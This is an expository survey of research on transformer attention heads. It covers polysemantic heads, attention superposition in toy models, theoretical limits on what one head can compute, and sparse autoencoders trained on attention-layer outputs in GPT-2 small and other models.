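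But different tokens can produce similar activations, so what looks like three behaviours to a reader might be a single one inside the head. To check this, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most:

1. Find the pairs of positions for which the head writes its largest outputs.
2. For each pair, record the query, the key and the output, meaning what the head writes from the attended position, scaled by its attention weight.
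3. Run PCA on the queries, the keys and the outputs separately.
4. Colour each point by behaviour, using simple rules based on the tokens, and see whether the colours form separate clusters.

All three plots showed clear clusters, one for each behaviour. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that this head is polysemantic, but they treat PCA as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. Clusters can differ in a direction that has no effect on the attention score. Behaviours can also separate along directions with too little variance to appear in the plot.

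Identifying a behaviour is also easier than finding its exact rule. When the year was varied in an otherwise fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the examples or the feature analysis had suggested that it would stop at 1986.

### The answer-selection head

The next head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions. PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters, which is evidence against the head having several functions. The texts on which it was most active might by themselves suggest otherwise, because none of them were multiple-choice questions.

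Luger and colleagues therefore broke the attention scores down into pairs of features. On a multiple-choice question, a query feature for being about to give an answer matched a key feature for "correct answer". The head used other features when the model classified the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue between two speakers, but the pairs had the same structure. The key feature marked something earlier in the text as relevant, and the query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content matching that mark. The OV circuit copied the marked content in every case they examined.

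Since the three kinds of text activate different features, the head could still have many narrow functions that merely look alike. To test for this, Luger and colleagues used what they call virtual weights. Let $f$ and $g$ be the directions of two features in the residual stream. The head's key matrix turns them into $W_K f$ and $W_K g$, and the check compares these with

$$\cos(W_K f,\; W_K g)$$

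If $f$ and $g$ are almost at right angles but this value is close to 1, the head gives them nearly the same key, so queries match both features in the same way, even though other parts of the model can tell them apart. After this projection, the features closest to "correct answer" marked relevant content in settings other than multiple choice. The query side gave a similar result. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

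This cosine depends partly on the choice of basis inside a head, which is arbitrary and doesn't affect the attention scores. Comparing $W_{QK} f$ with $W_{QK} g$ would avoid this problem, because those vectors determine the scores that the two features receive from any query.

Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head has one function, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and have no description of the function precise enough to be proved wrong. With such a description, a person or another model could go through many texts and count the exceptions. "Attends to whatever is relevant" is too loose for this because it would fit almost any head that helps the model.

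### The same-set suppression head

The third head, in a middle layer, attends between places, people and teams that don't belong together. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences that each say five cities are in one country, when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The weights fit this behaviour. With the averages subtracted, a country's query has a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a positive similarity (0.17), so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

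Many of the texts on which the head is most active don't fit the label "attends to the odd one out", although the earlier evidence fits it well. Some of these texts aren't about places, and others mention only places from the same region.

One puzzling text turned out to fit. In an account of a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia at the position of the "a". So the suppression head was attending from a country that didn't belong in the text to information about Zambia, which the tokens alone don't show. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

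They also tried 51 other African countries, and the median weight was 0.27, well above Zambia's but far below Ivory Coast's. Being the odd one out therefore explains only part of the attention. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what this head does with places. It is still unclear whether the rest belongs to the same function, and the 98% success rate can't settle this because it was measured on sentences built for one hypothesis.

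### Heads that help with several relations

All of these studies observe where a head attends. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) instead forced heads to attend to particular words and checked whether the translation improved. It used four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to translate from English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

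In these tasks the right word depends on context. English "it", for example, becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. The model sees several translations that differ in one word, and it is correct if it gives the right one the highest probability. To make a head put a total share $C$ of its attention on a chosen set $Y$ of words, Maka and colleagues changed the scaled score of each word in $Y$ to

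$$\tilde s = \log\left( \frac{C}{|Y|\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin Y} e^{s_k} \right)$$

and left all other scores alone. They set $C$ to 0.99. Testing every head with every pair of words would have taken too long, so they mostly tested the 3% of combinations for which gradients predicted the largest improvement.

Some heads improved accuracy for several such relations, in more than one language and for more than one kind of ambiguity. Maka and colleagues call these "general-purpose" heads, such as head 6 of layer 18 in EuroLLM 1.7B. The unmodified model chose the right German pronoun 83.14% of the time. Forcing this head to attend from the pronoun to the word it refers to raised accuracy by 3.00 points. Forcing the head to attend to the position where the model predicts that word raised accuracy by 2.64 points. On the indirect-object task, another head in the same model increased the right name's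 lead for five different relations between names.

Maka and colleagues suspect that a head that helps with several tasks writes some shared component useful for those tasks, although the head may look polysemantic. For example, a head whose OV circuit passed on the gender of whatever word it attended to could help with many relations while performing one function.

The experiment also measures what a head could contribute if it attended to a particular word, which may differ from what it normally does. Many heads that already attended strongly to the relevant word brought no improvement when forced to attend to it more. For two of these heads, lowering the attention didn't significantly reduce accuracy either. Maka and colleagues suggest that these two are redundant because other heads attend to the same words.

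### Splitting a head into its functions

A head has room for several functions because its matrices can hold several separate rules. Suppose a simplified line-width head has only two behaviours. Let $p$ be the direction for "the second part of a year", $y$ the direction for "the token 1" and $n$ the direction for "a line break", all of length 1 and at right angles. The scaled scores and outputs could come from

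$$W_{QK} = 6\,p\,y^\top + 6\,n\,n^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = a\,y^\top + b\,n^\top$$

The second part of a year then gives "1" a score of 6 and everything else 0, and a line break gives other line breaks a score of 6 and everything else 0. The head writes $a$ when it attends to "1" and $b$ when it attends to a line break. If $a$ and $b$ point in different directions, later layers can distinguish the two behaviours. The two rules together use two of the head's 64 or 128 dimensions.

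Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. This isn't possible for a neuron in an MLP layer, because it always writes in the same direction. If it responds to two unrelated things, later layers can distinguish them only by using the outputs of other neurons.

A single head has limited capacity, though. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* proves that there is a pair of tasks for which a head, with a linear classifier reading its output, can easily support either task alone but can support both only if its values have many dimensions or high numerical precision. The theorem applies when the same output has to serve both tasks. Heads like the line-width head mostly avoid this problem because years and line breaks occur at different positions.

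Luger and colleagues propose a stronger test of polysemanticity than PCA or virtual weights, although they haven't carried it out. For the line-width head, the test would be to find weights for three new heads, each with only one of the three behaviours, whose outputs add up to the original head's output.

In the simplified example, the obvious split gives one head the terms with $p$, $y$ and $a$, and the other head the terms with $n$ and $b$. The result nearly matches the original head, but not exactly, because softmax normalizes each new head's scores separately. For example, suppose the second part of a year can attend to 100 positions, including one "1" and five line breaks. The original head gives "1" a weight of about 0.80 and the five line breaks a total of 0.01. In the new line-break head, all scores are 0, so attention is spread evenly and the line breaks get a total of 0.05. This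 head therefore writes five times as much of $b$ as the original did. A better split would give each new head an attention sink.

A successful split might not prove that a head is polysemantic, either. One could also try to divide the answer-selection head into a part for multiple choice and a part for sentiment, since the two use different features. Comparing the total size of the parts with the size of the original head could help here. In the example, the original head uses two dimensions and the new heads use one each, so splitting adds no dimensions. If the answer-selection head gives its various features the same keys, each part would need its own copy of those key directions, and the parts together would be larger than the original.

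Luger and colleagues expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three units and keep the answer-selection head as one unit with many dimensions. They don't know whether other heads help perform any of these functions. If they do, splitting the line-width head alone would recover only part of each shared function.

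## One function spread over several heads

The line-width head combines several functions in one head. The reverse also happens: several heads can carry out one function together, and someone who reads them one at a time may find no head that performs it. The terms for this need some care:

| Term | Meaning | If we remove one of the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Each head performs the function on its own | The function survives |
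| Distributed computation | The heads perform the function only together | The function weakens or fails |
| Attention superposition | A layer performs more distinct attention computations than it has heads, by spreading them over shared heads | Several functions may change at once |

Redundancy and distributed computation describe a single function, while attention superposition describes a whole layer. If a layer has four heads and each performs three functions without help from the others, the layer has twelve functions but no attention superposition, because no function is spread across heads. If the four heads jointly perform one function, the computation is distributed, but there is still no attention superposition because the layer has fewer functions than heads.

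Feature superposition concerns what a vector stores, whereas attention superposition concerns the operations that move information between positions. Neither implies the other, since orthogonal features can be updated by shared heads, and heads that each do one thing can read from a residual stream whose features are in superposition.

### Why heads might share the work

Suppose a head attends from position $i$ to an earlier token A with weight $\alpha_i$. It adds $\alpha_i W_{OV}\, x_A$ to the residual stream. The weight depends on the destination, but the vector $W_{OV}\, x_A$ doesn't, because the OV circuit receives only the source. The head can write more or less of this vector at different destinations, but it can't write a different one. With two heads, the layer adds

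$$\alpha^1_i\, W^1_{OV}\, x_A + \alpha^2_i\, W^2_{OV}\, x_A$$

and the proportions of the two vectors can change from one destination to the next.

Suppose that after an earlier A, a model should predict X at token B, Y at token C and Z at token D. When head 1 attends to A, it adds (2, −2, 1.2) to the logits of X, Y and Z. When head 2 attends to A, it adds (−2, 2, 1.2). A head that isn't needed attends to an attention sink and writes nothing. Only head 1 attends to A at token B, and only head 2 does at token C. At token D both heads attend to A, and their outputs sum to (0, 0, 2.4), which favors Z.

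| Destination | Heads attending to A | Logits of X, Y, Z | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | head 1 | 2, −2, 1.2 | X |
| C | head 2 | −2, 2, 1.2 | Y |
| D | both | 0, 0, 2.4 | Z |

For source D, head 1 contributes most to X and head 2 contributes most to Y, so neither looks like a head that predicts Z. The model still predicts Z because the two heads' contributions cancel for both X and Y but add up for Z. Removing head 1 changes the prediction to Y, and removing head 2 changes it to X. If the heads were redundant, removing either one would leave the prediction unchanged.

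The margin at B is small. If X, Y and Z are the only options, X gets a probability of 68%. Tripling the outputs of both heads raises this to 92%.

Two heads can select among more than three answers. Suppose each answer has its own angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, and head 1 adds $\cos\theta$ to that answer's logit while head 2 adds $\sin\theta$. A destination whose two attention weights are in the ratio $\cos\theta : \sin\theta$ then ranks that answer first. In principle the number of answers is unlimited, but answers with neighbouring angles get nearly equal logits, so the heads need larger outputs to separate them.

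### Skip-trigrams, and a correction

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed attention head superposition based on a very similar task. The task used skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together make a particular next token likely. A one-layer model can learn fixed associations of this kind. The researchers chose skip-trigrams that share an earlier token but lead to different answers, and called them OV-incoherent because a single OV circuit would have to give several answers for the same earlier token.

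The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which chosen skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models encoded each one across at least two heads. With many skip-trigrams, diagrams of the connections became too complex to read, so this finding comes from small cases. At the time, the researchers did not understand the algorithm the models had learned.

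Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) worked out the algorithm for a simpler model with two heads. Suppose that "0 … 1" should lead to 4 and "0 … 2" to 5:

1. Head 0 always attends to the current token. It raises the answer that would be right if a 0 had occurred earlier, which is 4 after a 1 and 5 after a 2.
2. Head 1 attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head 0's output.

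If the text contains a 0, head 0's output remains. If it doesn't, the two heads' outputs cancel and all tokens stay equally likely. The OV circuits have access to the destination token here because both heads can attend to it. Two heads can handle many of these skip-trigrams this way with zero loss. In trained models, the division between heads was less neat, and each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams.

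After this, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description, because the number of computations depends on how they are counted. Counting skip-trigrams gives more computations than heads, but counting "propose an answer" and "cancel it if there was no 0" gives two computations for two heads. One critic concluded that a model can seem to pack in extra computations merely because the analyst has divided the task into units that the model doesn't use. The same objection applies to the example with X, Y and Z. It shows that two heads can share three answers, but a trained model might solve the task by cancellation instead.

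### Five attention units on two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) avoids the counting problem by fixing the units in advance. The researchers generated five attention units, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, both highly sparse (most entries were zero). The OV matrices stayed the same across samples, but each sample had new random attention patterns and a new random residual stream. The target was the units' combined output, passed through a ReLU.

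The model that had to reproduce this target had only two heads. It received the five patterns and learned a mixing matrix $M$ that blended them into two, and it used the same matrix to blend the five OV matrices into two. If $A^u$ and $W^u$ are the pattern and OV matrix of unit $u$, and the rows of $R$ are the residual vectors, the output before the ReLU is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2} \Big(\sum_u M_{hu} A^u\Big) R \,\Big(\sum_v M_{hv} W^v\Big)^{\!\top} = \sum_{u,v} (m_u \cdot m_v)\, A^u R\, (W^v)^\top$$

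where $m_u$ is column $u$ of $M$, a vector with one entry per head. The terms with $u = v$ are the five outputs the model should produce. The others are interference, in which one unit's pattern moves information through another unit's OV matrix.

With five heads, the five vectors $m_u$ could all be at right angles and would not interfere, but with two heads they have to lie in a plane. For example, five equally spaced vectors of length 1 in a plane have dot products of 0.31 with their neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. This is the same trade-off as for features in activations, with heads in place of dimensions. When the researchers plotted the learned vectors, the arrangement strongly resembled those that Elhage, Hume and colleagues had found for features in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

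The arrangement depended on sparse OV matrices. Anthropic mostly saw no superposition when the matrices were dense. A likely reason is that a sparse OV matrix reads and writes only a few coordinates, so most interference misses the coordinates that matter, and the ReLU removes some of the rest. A dense OV matrix spreads the interference over every coordinate.

This is the clearest example of attention superposition, because there are five units by construction and only two heads. But it leaves out most of what makes attention difficult. The model receives the attention patterns as input instead of computing them from queries and keys. The setup doesn't force the blended patterns to be positive or to sum to 1, as softmax would. Blending is also the only strategy available to the model, whereas the skip-trigram models could have learned a different one. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

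### Undoing the sharing

If heads share functions, a layer with more heads might be able to separate those functions again. In 2023, another group tested this by training a one-layer model with four heads on five skip-trigrams, from "0 … 1" leading to 6 through "0 … 5" leading to 10. They assigned a skip-trigram to a head if the model still ranked the right answer first no matter which of the other heads they set to zero. By this standard, four of the skip-trigrams each belonged to a single head. The fifth, "0 … 4" leading to 9, depended on all four heads.

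They then trained a new layer with eight heads to reproduce the outputs of the original. In this layer, which they call a gated attention block, each head has a small extra set of query and key weights. These produce a gate $G^h_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of positions, and the head multiplies its attention pattern by this gate. For each pair of positions, training penalizes

$$\Big(\sum_h \big(G^h_{ij}\big)^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

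A single fully open gate adds 1 to the penalty, but two half-open gates add 1.59, so the penalty is lower when the information moves through one head. The group also normalized the value and output weights, which kept the layer from reducing the penalty by shrinking every gate and compensating with larger outputs.

In the new layer, every skip-trigram belonged to a single head, including the one that had depended on all four. The group got the same result with two other trained models and with models whose weights they had set by hand so that heads shared skip-trigrams in a known way.

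The models with hand-set weights are the stronger test because the group knew the correct answer for them. For the trained models, the group did not work out how the original heads solved the task, but noticed that these heads didn't seem to put their full attention on the shared token. A trained model may have been using something like Anthropic's cancellation algorithm. If so, the new layer gives the same outputs by a different method, and its tidy heads don't correspond to anything in the original. The group also knew how many skip-trigrams there were, so they could give the new layer enough heads.

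The penalty is also limited to cases where several heads in one layer move information between the same two positions. It does not address a function spread over several layers, or heads that divide a task by attending to different tokens.

### Heads that attend to different tokens

Another toy model from 2023 has that last arrangement. Its inputs are sequences of integers that contain two signal tokens, each from 1 to 4, among irrelevant tokens from 5 to 11. Each sequence ends in 0, where the model must report the two signals, regardless of their order. There are ten possible answers, including repeats such as 3 and 3. The researchers called the task OV-coherent because the destination is always the same token. The task is difficult because the right output for one signal depends on the other signal, elsewhere in the sequence.

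A one-layer model with two heads of width 5 solved the task perfectly. Each head had learned a strict ranking of the signals and attended to the highest-ranked one present. In one example, head 0 had the order 2, 3, 4, 1 and head 1 had the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2. Because the orders are opposite, when two different signals are present, each head always attends to a different one.

The order also carries information. If head 0 attends to 3, there is no 2 in the sequence, since the head would otherwise have attended to the 2. It can therefore leave out the answer "2 and 3". In idealized form, the heads raise these answers:

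| Signal attended to | Head 0 raises | Head 1 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 |
| 2 | 1-2, 2-2, 2-3, 2-4 | 2-2 |
| 3 | 1-3, 3-3, 3-4 | 2-3, 3-3 |
| 4 | 1-4, 4-4 | 2-4, 3-4, 4-4 |

On a sequence with a 3 and a 4, head 0 attends to the 3 and raises the answers 1-3, 3-3 and 3-4. Head 1 attends to the 4 and raises 2-4, 3-4 and 4-4. The only answer both heads raise is 3-4. If the signals are 3 and 3, both heads attend to a 3, and the only answer they both raise is 3-3. The trained heads followed this scheme only roughly.

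An OV circuit receives only the source token as input, but the model shows that its weights can also use information about the rest of the text, because which source the head attends to depends on the other tokens present. Interpreting what such a head writes therefore requires knowing which tokens would have drawn its attention away.

A single head of width 4 can do the whole task, so this is not an example of attention superposition, although ten answers from two heads may look like one. The head attends equally to both signals, and each signal raises every answer that contains it. If a signal adds 3 to its own repeat and 2 to its other pairs, a sequence with signals 3 and 4 gives a total of 4 to 3-4, 3 each to 3-3 and 4-4, and at most 2 to any other answer. (Averaging inside the head halves these totals without changing their order.) The researchers later accepted the criticism that spreading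 a function over heads is not enough for superposition in the strict sense.

The experiment does show that models distribute a function across heads without being forced to. Two-head models kept the opposite orders even when each head was wide enough to do the task alone. Two heads of width 1 also solved the task, but the narrowest heads sometimes used a different method, in which both split their attention over the same signals. The researchers found this method much harder to interpret. They did not vary how often the signals appeared, although this frequency matters a great deal for superposition of features.

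### Functions that one head cannot compute

For some functions, a single head really is insufficient. The example already mentioned is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is on. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* credits Viswanathan with a short proof that one head followed by a linear classifier can't compute it. Suppose the head gives every 0 a weight of $a$ before normalization and every 1 a weight of $b$, with values $v_0$ and $v_1$. The input 00 then produces $v_0$, the input 11 produces $v_1$, and both 01 and 10 produce

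$$\frac{a\,v_0 + b\,v_1}{a + b}$$

This point lies on the line segment between $v_0$ and $v_1$. A linear classifier divides the space into two sides, and if both ends of a segment are on one side, so is everything between them. XOR requires the ends to be on one side and the point between them on the other. Making the head wider or its numbers more precise doesn't change this.

Two heads are enough. Let head 1 weight a 1 nine times as heavily as a 0 and write +1 for every 1 it reads. Let head 2 do the opposite, weighting a 0 nine times as heavily as a 1, and write −1 for every 1:

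| Input | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.4 on the sum gives XOR. Head 1 alone indicates whether at least one bit is on, and head 2 mostly indicates whether both are. XOR appears only in the sum, so the computation is distributed across the two heads, and neither could replace the other.

The paper extends the result to $n$ bits, where XOR is true if an odd number of them are on. If a polynomial of degree $D$ reads the output of $H$ heads, and its sign gives the answer, then

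$$D \times H \ge n$$

The proof treats each head's output as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in the bits. Putting $H$ such fractions over a common denominator gives polynomials of degree at most $H$, and a readout of degree $D$ raises this to at most $DH$. By an older theorem, no polynomial of degree below $n$ has the right sign on every input. Eight bits therefore require eight heads with a linear readout, but only four with a quadratic one. The bound doesn't depend on the heads' width, so wider heads can't make up for missing ones as a more complex readout can. The bound is also tight, since some choice of heads and readout works whenever $DH \ge n$, and the heads can be quite narrow.

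The paper's capacity limit on heads with two functions comes from a pair of tasks where width does help, finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list. A head can find the smallest by giving small numbers much more weight than large ones, but finding the largest requires the reverse, and a single head has only one weight for each number. The paper shows that two heads can do both tasks if the size of their value vectors grows with the logarithm of the range of numbers. For one head, the number of dimensions multiplied by a measure of their precision has to grow much faster, roughly with the square root of the range or with the length of the list, whichever is smaller.

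Reducing interference may be another reason that work is divided among attention heads. Related research that the paper cites finds that when heads share a fixed total of query and key dimensions, a layer with many heads can memorize more relationships between tokens than a layer with one head, because the relationships interfere less with each other.

In most transformers, an MLP layer follows the attention layer and can compute XOR from the output of one head that counts the bits. The theorems on how many heads a function needs therefore apply most directly where a layer's output feeds into a linear map, as when heads act directly on the logits. A trained model may still use more heads than it needs, as the model with opposite preference orders did.

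### When the correct computation is known

In ordinary language models, nobody knows which units the heads should correspond to. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* avoids this problem by using artificial sequences, each generated by several independent hidden processes.

*Transformers learn factored representations* describes two ways to track such processes. A model could represent the probability of every combination of states. Five processes of three states each have 243 combinations, which takes 242 numbers. Or the model could track each process separately, which takes only 10 numbers and loses no information if the processes stay independent given the tokens seen so far. Transformers learned to track the processes separately, storing each in its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. Early in training they tended to do this even when hidden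 dependencies between the processes made it less accurate.

Although the information is separated, the heads need not match the processes one to one. Theory fixes only the heads' combined contribution, so heads can share a process or mix several. How heads divide the processes depends partly on the spectrum of the generating process, which governs how fast old tokens lose their relevance. Shared heads alone therefore don't show that a layer has too few heads.

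To make sense of such layers, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces effective subspace attention. This is a single number that combines attention patterns with OV circuits to measure what the whole layer contributes within one process's subspace. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose head $h$ multiplies whatever it reads in the subspace of process $F$ by a number $c^F_h$. The effective attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

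$$e^F_{ij} = \sum_h c^F_h A^h_{ij}$$

Take two heads that read from two earlier tokens:

| | Earlier token 1 | Earlier token 2 | Factor for process F | Factor for process G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Effective attention for F | 1 | 0 | | |
| Effective attention for G | 0 | 1 | | |

Both heads attend to both tokens and contribute to both processes, so their attention patterns are hard to interpret individually. But in the layer's combined output, process F draws only on token 1 and process G only on token 2. A layer with a separate head for each process would have the same effective attention on this input, although the two layers could differ on other inputs.

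An analyst who looked at these heads separately might call them polysemantic or conclude that they had no clear function, and so miss the simple rule they implement together. But computing effective attention requires knowing the subspaces, which theory provides here. In a language model, researchers would have to find the subspaces first, and any mistake in finding them would carry over into the result.

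In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study how heads specialize during training, using a mathematical model whose task depends on information at a single position. At first none of the heads specializes. Then they align, one after another, with the different directions that carry the signal. The model is meant to explain why, in practice, some heads specialize in stages while many others remain redundant. A layer can therefore contain both specialized and redundant heads, so a finding about two of its heads may not hold for the rest.

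The evidence from trained language models is so far indirect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes query and key weights into pieces, none of which sits in a single head, and describes this as weak evidence of distributed computation. Jermyn and colleagues came to think attention superposition moderately more likely after features restricted to one head performed worse.

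## Dictionaries trained on attention outputs

Researchers who study attention heads one at a time can miss a function that several heads share. A sparse autoencoder trained on a whole attention layer avoids this problem, because its features are directions in the joint output of all the heads. The survey of GPT-2 small's heads relied on such dictionaries.

### How the method works

Kissane and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each layer, as follows:

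1. At position $i$, take each head's weighted average of the values, $r_i^h = \sum_j A^h_{ij} v^h_j$, before the output matrix.
2. Join the averages of all heads into one vector $z_i$. In GPT-2 small, 12 heads of width 64 give 768 numbers.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors with the usual loss, $\lVert z_i - \hat z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_m f_m$. The copy is $\hat z_i = \sum_m f_m d_m + b$, where the $f_m$ are the feature activations and every direction $d_m$ has length 1.

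Without the fixed length, training could reduce the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer, and the description would be no sparser. (One of the models, Gemma-2B, had a variant of this loss.)

They joined the heads' outputs because a dictionary for a single head can't represent a feature that several heads produce together. They stopped before the output matrix because each head still has its own segment of $z_i$ at that point, which lets them trace a feature back to heads. The layer's final output is a linear function of $z_i$, so they expected to find the same features in both.

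But the two places are not quite equivalent. The squared error on $z_i$ gives a direction that $W_O$ almost erases the same weight as one it amplifies. It also depends on the arbitrary choice of basis inside each head. For example, doubling a head's $W_V$ and halving its block of $W_O$ leaves the model unchanged but doubles that head's segment of $z_i$. Errors in that segment would then count more in training, and the head scores used in the survey, which compare the lengths of the segments of $d_m$, would shift towards that head.

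### Tracing a feature to heads and positions

Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a linear function of $z_i$. Let $w_m$ be row $m$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, and cut it into one segment $w_m^h$ per head. Leaving out the biases,

$$w_m \cdot z_i = \sum_h w_m^h \cdot r_i^h = \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\big(w_m^h \cdot v_j^h\big)$$

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one head reading from one position. Summing a head's terms over all positions gives that head's attribution, and summing a position's terms over all heads gives that source position's attribution. Unlike the scores in the survey, which are fixed for each feature, these attributions change from text to text.

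Suppose a text begins "Which river is", and one feature stands for being in a question that starts with "Which". At the position of "is", two heads contribute:

| | Which | river | is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Head 1, $w \cdot v$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | |
| Head 1, contribution | 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Head 2, $w \cdot v$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
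| Head 2, contribution | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Both heads | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

Head 1 accounts for 66% of the total, and the word "Which" for 89%. If the encoder bias is −3, the feature's activation is 0.8, and removing either head turns it off. If the bias is −1, either head can activate the feature alone. The attributions are identical in both cases, so they don't show whether the feature requires both heads or only one of them. The bias is part of the dictionary, not the model, so even if removing one head turns the feature off, that doesn't prove that later layers depend on both.

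### Quality and kinds of features

To test a dictionary, Kissane and colleagues replaced $z_i$ with $\hat z_i$ in the model and measured the share of loss recovered. This share is 100% if the model predicts as well as before, and 0% if it predicts as badly as it does when the layer's output is set to zero. The table gives results for some of their dictionaries, with layers counted from 0. GELU-2L is a small two-layer model.

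| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| GELU-2L, layer 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The last column is based on only 30 features per layer, and for layer 8 the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77%. It also leaves out dead features (those that almost never activate). Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that setting the output to zero may be too harsh a baseline, which would make the recovered loss look better than it is.

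Three families of features appeared in all the models. Induction features predict a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, local context features are active within a stretch of text such as a question, and high-level context features respond to the topic of the whole text, such as pets. GPT-2 small also had features for successors, duplicate tokens, names and copy suppression. The heads with the largest scores for these features had often already been labelled by other researchers.

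One induction feature in GELU-2L predicts "board" when the current token came right before "board" earlier in the text. Head L1H6 accounted for 94% of the variance in this feature's activation. The feature stayed off when other tokens repeated and when the model predicted "board" for a different reason, as after "ran her fingernails on a chalk". Kissane and colleagues then looked for similar features and found 586 with a score of at least 0.6 for L1H6. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little to do with the head.

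These 586 features make up about 5% of the dictionary's live features. The dictionary describes L1H6 in more detail than the label "induction head" does, but the description is much longer because it lists hundreds of tokens the head can predict. Kissane and colleagues warn that bigger models may need extremely large dictionaries if there are many such families with one feature per token.

The dictionary was more helpful for two heads in GPT-2 small that seemed redundant. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but the top features of L5H1 responded when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier passage. This suggested that L5H1 specializes in longer matches, and two tests that did not use the dictionary confirmed it. On random tokens, the induction score of L5H1 rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches, while L5H5 already scored about 0.7 with one.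 In real text with longer matches, Kissane and colleagues changed a token so that only one still matched. The average score of L5H1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5 still scored 0.43. The two heads therefore duplicate each other only on some inputs.

### What "and" does in the indirect-object circuit

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", earlier heads signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who described this circuit, left open how the model represents that position. The model could use the distance between the two mentions, for example, or the first mention's place in the sentence.

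Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of layer 5 with its features plus the remaining error, then set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the right name's average lead by more than 0.2 logits. All three responded to repeated tokens that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal records on which side of "and" the name first appeared.

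To check this without the dictionary, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from a different prompt. This prompt had other names and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. When the other prompt differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept about 43%. With other words in place of "and", it kept between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"), so a word with a similar meaning may preserve part of the signal.

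The features also changed the account of a later step in the circuit, where S-inhibition heads are supposed to lower the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues followed the signal from layer 5 through one of these heads, L8H6, to the name mover L9H9. When the repeated name came after "and", the signal lowered attention to it, as expected. When the repeated name came before "and", the signal raised attention to the other name, which is the right answer, so "S-inhibition" describes only part of what L8H6 does.

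However, the dictionaries couldn't cover the whole circuit. In layers 1 to 6, replacing a layer's output with the dictionary's copy left the logit difference roughly unchanged. The copies were too inaccurate in layer 0 and in the layers from 7 on, which contain the S-inhibition heads and name movers. Kissane and colleagues suspect that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that most of these features are too rare for the dictionary to learn.

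### One dictionary for two layers

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic used dictionaries to look for representations that span layers. They trained the dictionaries on the value vectors $v_j^h$, before attention weights are applied. They chose layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model because these contained the clearest induction heads. They trained one dictionary on the concatenated value vectors of layer 4, another on those of layer 10, and a third on those of both layers.

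To compare the third, two-layer dictionary with the other two, Jermyn and colleagues added up the L0 values of the other two and combined their errors. At equal error, the two-layer dictionary needed about half as many active features as the other two together. They consider this significant evidence of attention representations that span layers, though they describe their results as preliminary.

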